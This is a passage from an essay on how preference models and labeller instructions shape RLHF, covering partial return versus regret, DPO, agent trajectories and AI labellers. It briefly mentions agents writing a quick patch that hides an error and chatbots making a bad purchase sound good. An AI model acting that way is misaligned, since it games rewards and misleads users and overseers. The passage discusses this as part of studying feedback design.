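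Labellers would also have to accept the rule. A legislature can follow rules of procedure without losing its authority, but it can normally change them. Labellers could likewise look at cases in which judging outcomes and judging decisions lead to different answers, and then choose which to judge. If they had the right to decide, an agreement rating of 4.2 would be a strong reason to reconsider the rule, because they would often be giving answers that they rejected.

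Coyne recommends collecting separate data for different qualities instead of giving labellers the same role for all of them. The same reasoning applies to preference models. A company could train labellers to judge a robot's style by the company's own rule, then ask a representative group an open question about how much danger the robot should be allowed to create for bystanders.

### The default question also shapes answers

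Supporters of shaping can reply that every designer has to ask some question, and that keeping the usual one also influences labellers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", to reduce their own influence, but a learner that assumed partial return would still misread the answers.

Other default settings also affect labellers' answers. Designers decide whether labellers compare or rate, whether they can say "I don't know", and what they see before they begin, such as a video of the system making a mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects gave conflicting answers when asked in two different ways, although neither way was obviously biased.

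This reply refutes the idea that an ordinary interface reveals preferences without affecting them, but it doesn't follow that all influence is equally acceptable. "Which path do you prefer?" lets labellers consider whatever they think matters. A rule against considering what happens next excludes one particular reason for preferring a path, and practice with corrections makes it harder for labellers to return to that reason. The designer also has an interest in the result if the rule makes training cheaper.

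A fair comparison would apply the same tests to both interfaces. Researchers could randomly assign equivalent questions to different groups, reverse the order of the options, and repeat a few pairs later. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that testing every label would be expensive, but suggest that a small set of repeated items could be enough to detect problems. If two reasonable default questions lead to different policies, the designer cannot justify either one just by saying it is standard.

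### What disclosure would add

D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate whose values a deployed system reflects. For shaped feedback, a useful disclosure would include:

- the exact question, display and instructions, with the practice examples and corrections;
- the role that the labellers had, how the company selected them, and whom it excluded;
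- the preference model, and why the company chose it;
- how often labellers agreed with the rule, and how an untrained group answered the same pairs;
- how the company combined conflicting answers.

A preference dataset has to include the question people were asked. Someone who received the partial return group's labels without the question would see only that people had chosen A over B, and might fit a regret model to answers about the score so far. With the question, another researcher could choose a suitable preference model or decide that the labels can't be used for a new study. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set a good example by publishing their interfaces, code and data.

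Disclosure would also make it harder to shift responsibility unfairly. Coyne warns that a company could claim to follow independent labellers while keeping most of the control through its instructions and filters. If the resulting system caused harm, the labellers would appear partly responsible for decisions they had never been free to make. Publishing the training materials and exclusions would let outsiders check the company's claim.

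Telling labellers how a company will use their answers would not make an uncertain preference more definite, or give labellers any power to change a rule they reject. It may also change their answers, as it did in the ultimatum game. That change is a bias to measure if a designer wants to know how people ordinarily behave, but labellers with the authority to decide how a system should behave need this information, because they cannot make that decision without knowing that their answers will determine the system's behaviour.

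## What carries over to training language models

The experiments with labellers used games in which a van or spaceship makes several moves. Chatbot labellers usually compare two complete responses to the same prompt. In that case partial return and regret predict the same answers, so a developer gains nothing by training labellers to follow either.

### When a response counts as one action

In the usual account of language-model training, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the task then ends. Hejna and colleagues show how this simplifies the regret model. No reward can follow the response, so the regret of response a to prompt s is:

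regret(a) = V(s) − r(s, a)

Here V(s) is the reward of the best possible response. It is the same for both responses, because both answer the same prompt, and it cancels when the preference model compares them:

regret(b) − regret(a) = r(s, a) − r(s, b)

The right-hand side is the difference in partial return. For example, suppose the best possible response would earn 5, and a labeller sees two responses that earn 3 and 2. Their regrets are 2 and 3. The responses differ by 1 in both partial return and regret, so both models predict that 73% of labellers will prefer the one that earns 3.

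Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation. It expresses the reward as:

r(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + V(s)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this training, and β sets how strongly the method keeps π close to π_ref. V(s) now also includes the penalty for moving away from π_ref. It depends on every possible response, so nobody could calculate it exactly for a language model, but it cancels when two responses are compared. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of contrastive preference learning in which tasks have only one step.

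A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *From r to Q\** (2024) derives DPO again with each token as a separate action. Partial return and regret still rank responses the same way as long as labellers compare complete responses, because both responses start from the same prompt, both have ended, and adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text.

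### Two explanations of the same method

Conversations often continue after a response, but *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that developers trained OpenAI's ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow as if each response ended the task. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, so rewards from later turns don't count in training. The paper calls this decision unexplained, because rewards in a task with many steps are normally added up over all of them. The labels cannot justify the decision, since the partial return of a single response doesn't depend on the discount factor.

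Suppose a user asks a language model for help with a tax form. A general answer gets a reward of 2, and the user leaves. Asking which country the user lives in gets a reward of 0, but allows an answer on the next turn that gets 5. The model should give the general answer if the discount factor is 0, but ask the question if the factor is above 0.4.

Knox and colleagues avoid this choice by assuming that labellers judge by regret. The learned scores are then optimal advantages, which already account for later turns. If labellers don't discount the future, asking the question scores 0 and the general answer scores −3. The model only has to pick the higher-scoring response, so no discount factor is needed.

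Developers can use the same code under either preference model, because only the meaning of the scores changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that both are practical for language models, but the derivation from regret seems preferable because it doesn't set the discount factor arbitrarily.

The success of chatbots therefore can't show which explanation is correct, but labels could, because the two models make different predictions once the conversation continues. In the tax example, the partial return model predicts that 88% of labellers will prefer the general answer, while the regret model predicts that 95% will prefer the question.

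The difference would also matter to a developer who wanted a reward function for whole conversations, so that a model could learn from their long-term results. Each assumption would then require a different learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues consider the extra computation for regret a research challenge in tasks this complex.

### Why the choice returns for unfinished work

Language models increasingly work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. A labeller may see only part of the work, in which case the value of the state where that part ends no longer cancels out of the comparison.

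Suppose two agents have to repair a program. Each step subtracts 1 from an agent's total reward, a working repair adds 10, and a quick patch that hides the error adds 2. The best route takes three steps, so the starting state has a value of 7. After two steps, agent A has read the code and found the fault, and needs one more step to repair it. Agent B has written the patch, and needs six more steps to undo it and make a proper repair.

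| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return so far | −2 | 0 |
| Optimal value of the end state | 9 | 4 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

The partial return model predicts a 12% chance that A is preferred, and the regret model predicts a 95% chance. If labellers waited until both agents had made a proper repair, A's total would be 7 and B's would be 4, and both models would predict 95%.

Developers can thus avoid much of the problem by showing labellers finished work. The preference models can still predict different preferences when the outcome depends on luck, as in the lottery example or when an agent runs an untested command on a live system and happens to succeed.

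*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* similarly argues that evaluators may judge a partial chain of reasoning by how they expect it to end. It proposes RePO, a regret-based alternative to DPO, and tests it on two small Qwen models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model solved 80.5% after training with RePO and 77.3% with DPO. The larger model solved 90.6% with RePO and 87.9% with DPO. KTO, which learns from separate good and bad labels instead of pairs, did slightly better than RePO with the larger model, at 90.8%.

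In another test, the researchers added 30,000 pairs that ranked a complete correct solution above the same solution with its ending removed. This raised DPO's score with the smaller model from 72.6% to 77.7% and hardly changed RePO's. The paper concludes that RePO already favours complete solutions, while DPO has to learn this from data. But DPO reached 77.3% without these pairs in the paper's main results, so they may have helped much less than the comparison suggests.

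The labels for the mathematics experiments depended on whether the final answer was correct. The results therefore support regret as a way to learn from such labels, but don't show how people judge unfinished reasoning.

### What labellers of conversations and agents were asked

When a conversation has several turns, developers normally ask labellers to judge only the last response, according to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some developers ask labellers to choose a response at every turn and continue the conversation with the chosen one. These labellers know that more turns will follow, so they have a reason to consider how each response will affect the rest of the conversation.

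Feedback on multi-turn interactions is still fairly scarce. *InterMT* (2025), which collected human preferences over conversations with text and images, describes the area as underexplored. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely used such feedback in training.

Recent datasets on agents differ in how much of the work labellers judge. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) contains 6,858 comparisons from people who asked two unnamed models to build a website and then voted for the result they preferred. The researchers kept only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes using the sites. The dataset also records each agent's steps, but people voted on the finished websites, so partial return and regret should usually agree.

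Labellers for *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) judged whether an agent in the middle of a task should answer immediately or first use a tool to get updated information. The researchers presented 1,864 situations at three different times each, because information that is reliable now may be out of date later. Labellers could choose either action firmly or say that they were unsure but leaned towards it. Their agreement was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then excluded 2,576 of the 5,592 cases because the average answer was not clear enough. The question is close to regret for a single step, since labellers have to consider what the tool would add before judging whether to use it.

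*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) assigned the preferences in advance. Eight people each spent about 40 hours carrying out tasks on a phone, once as someone who puts privacy first and once as someone who puts usefulness first, which produced 302 trajectories. The pairs show how people act on an assigned priority, but not how they would compare two attempts by their own standards.

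*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) used the median score from three AI judges, who each rated every trajectory from 1 to 5 with a rubric, a list of scoring criteria. Two people then chose the better trajectory in each of a sample of pairs, also using rubrics. Even when scoring one trajectory at a time, a judge who sees unfinished work must decide whether to count what would happen next. Marklund and Van Roy suggest in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that bootstrapped return could model ratings in addition to choices.

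Another approach is to show labellers the consequences of a chatbot's advice. In *RLHS* (2025), a user takes the advice, for example by buying a product, and a simulation shows whether the product meets the user's needs. The user judges the advice only after seeing this result. Labellers no longer have to predict the outcome, and the chatbot is rewarded less for making a bad purchase sound good. But the labels are only as accurate as the simulation, and one simulated outcome may depend more on luck than on the advice.

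### Criteria instead of a formula

Language-model developers already shape human feedback through the instructions they give to the people who provide it. Those instructions mostly explain what makes a response good, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people combine the things they value when making a choice.

InstructGPT is an early example. OpenAI chose the labellers partly because they agreed with its researchers, and gave them pages of instructions on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. OpenAI published the instructions in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy. Anthropic gave its workers more freedom for an early dataset and largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025).

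Criteria of this kind influence labellers more deeply than a preference model does. In the coin example, a criterion would specify what a coin is worth. But even detailed criteria may not determine which formula labellers should use. "Prefer the more truthful answer", for example, doesn't determine how to compare two half-finished research projects.

Developers now publish little about their instructions. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The developers all aimed for helpful, harmless and truthful responses, but rarely said which aim should take priority in a conflict. They were mostly open about the form of the labelling task but gave limited details of how they selected and trained labellers.

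Lambert reported in 2026 that developers and data vendors agree on detailed instructions for every task, and that outsiders normally don't see these instructions. In a typical contract, worth about $500,000, the developer discards much of the first batches of data as the goals and methods become more specific. Outsiders who see only the finished model can't tell whether it follows the final instructions.

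### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) recommends that anyone who collects labels choose between descriptive labelling, which records what different people believe, and prescriptive labelling, which has every annotator apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher who studies opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues warn that leaving the aim unclear produces data that serve neither purpose well.

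To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and asked them to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question and guidance | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' κ) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
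| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines made people agree more, but the new question and a short definition did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that new wording had less effect than training people. However, high agreement shows only that people applied the same guidelines, not that the guidelines define hate speech well.

Prescriptive labelling makes the chosen belief visible, so others can challenge it. But guidelines always have gaps, which labellers fill with their own judgement. Usually, nobody records which guideline led to which label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers report the guidelines they used for each item. A developer could then see whether two labellers disagreed about a guideline's meaning or relied on different guidelines.

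A project can also combine the two aims. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method is descriptive about what people value but prescriptive about how they compare segments. InstructGPT's instructions, by contrast, were prescriptive about values. A company that wants an agent to reflect its users' priorities could let them decide how much privacy matters, and still ask them to judge the agent by its decisions rather than by how lucky its outcomes were.

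### How much labellers decide for themselves

Buyl and colleagues measured how much room principles leave for labellers' own judgement. They used two datasets of human preferences about safety, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University (PKU-SafeRLHF). Their 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty", came from a project that had gathered them from the public. For each pair of responses, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which response, if either, each principle favoured.

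The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they either all favoured the same response or favoured neither. When they all favoured one response, people chose the other 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, and Anthropic had encouraged people to use their own intuitions. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some principles implied. The figures measure how often these 21 principles, as GPT-4o applied them, failed to predict people's choices, not how often people chose carelessly.

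The researchers also worked out which principles people favoured when they conflicted. They counted how often each one won, then used the logistic rule to give it a weight. In Anthropic's dataset, people gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism and sexism, and low priority to being helpful and protecting free speech. These priorities fit the dataset, which was mainly about avoiding harm.

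The next table compares people with AI labellers. The last two columns give the share of pairs of principles that each labeller ranked in the opposite order to people. A random ranking would average 50%.

| Labeller | Against the principles, Anthropic | Against the principles, PKU | Opposite order, Anthropic | Opposite order, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model, trained on people's choices | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
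| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

GPT-4o almost never went against the principles because it had also decided what they implied. The reward model's priorities were close to people's in both datasets. The general-purpose models did worse on Anthropic's data, where DeepSeek-V3's ranking of the principles was no closer to people's than a random one. All three models date from 2024, so current models may differ. The results still show that a model can apply principles consistently but rank them differently from the people whose labels it would replace.

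### What AI labellers change

A language model can apply the same rule to thousands of comparisons without getting tired, as people who learned to use regret may have. This makes the rule easier to follow, but someone still has to write it, and the model has to fill any gaps.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI gives the labelling model a list of written principles. Buyl and colleagues quote the company's explanation that the model uses one principle at a time to compare responses and sees each principle many times during training. So if two principles conflict, the label can depend on which one the model used. The company could rank the principles instead, but then it would have to decide which matters more.

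A scoring scheme can favour some values even without explicitly ranking them. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI feedback, scores responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions. A popular version reduces these scores to a single choice between two responses. *Helpful or Safe?* checked 500 of these choices against other scoring models. Two general-purpose models agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of them, but a model that scores safety agreed with only 45.2%, slightly worse than chance. The choices therefore seem to contain little of what the safety model measures. This may be because safety was not one of the four scores, but the study didn't test that explanation, since it changed only the scoring model used for checking. Testing it would require adding safety to the original instructions and labelling the same responses again.

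Using several AI judges can catch one judge's mistake but not a bias that they all share. *Aligning Agents via Planning* sends a trajectory for further review if its three scores differ by two points or more, and discards cases that remain unclear. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) has five judges compare whole conversations on ten qualities and give an overall preference. Even different models may share biases, since Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 generally had similar priorities. Human checks can also miss a shared bias if the people follow the same kind of rubric as the AI judges.

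Automatic labels can also reflect a preference model that nobody deliberately chose. A common way to score a step in a mathematical solution is to have a language model continue from that step several times and count how often the model reaches the right answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* objects that researchers often treat this score as a reward for the step, although it depends on the steps that follow.

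A step's score also depends on which model continues from it. Suppose a weak model reaches the right answer in 2 of 8 attempts after a clever but difficult step, and in 5 of 8 after a routine one. A stronger model also succeeds in 5 of 8 attempts after the routine step, but in 7 of 8 after the clever one. The clever step therefore scores higher than the routine one only when the stronger model continues. Developers who pick the model are making the same choice as a human labeller who decides how capable to assume the agent is.

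An AI labeller told to follow regret would need similar information. In the delivery game, researchers could give it the rewards and let it calculate the best route. For an agent that writes a research report, they would have to specify how many hours of delay are worth accepting to avoid one unsupported claim. Otherwise, the labeller's answers will reflect whatever priorities it learned in its own training.

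Researchers could measure how much the instruction matters by having one AI labeller compare the same unfinished attempts under three instructions. The first would simply ask which attempt is better, the second would tell the labeller to count only the work so far, and the third would tell it to assume the best possible continuation. Researchers could then train a policy on each set of labels and have people who had not seen the instructions judge the finished work. If the policies differed, these judgements would show which instruction came closest to what people wanted.
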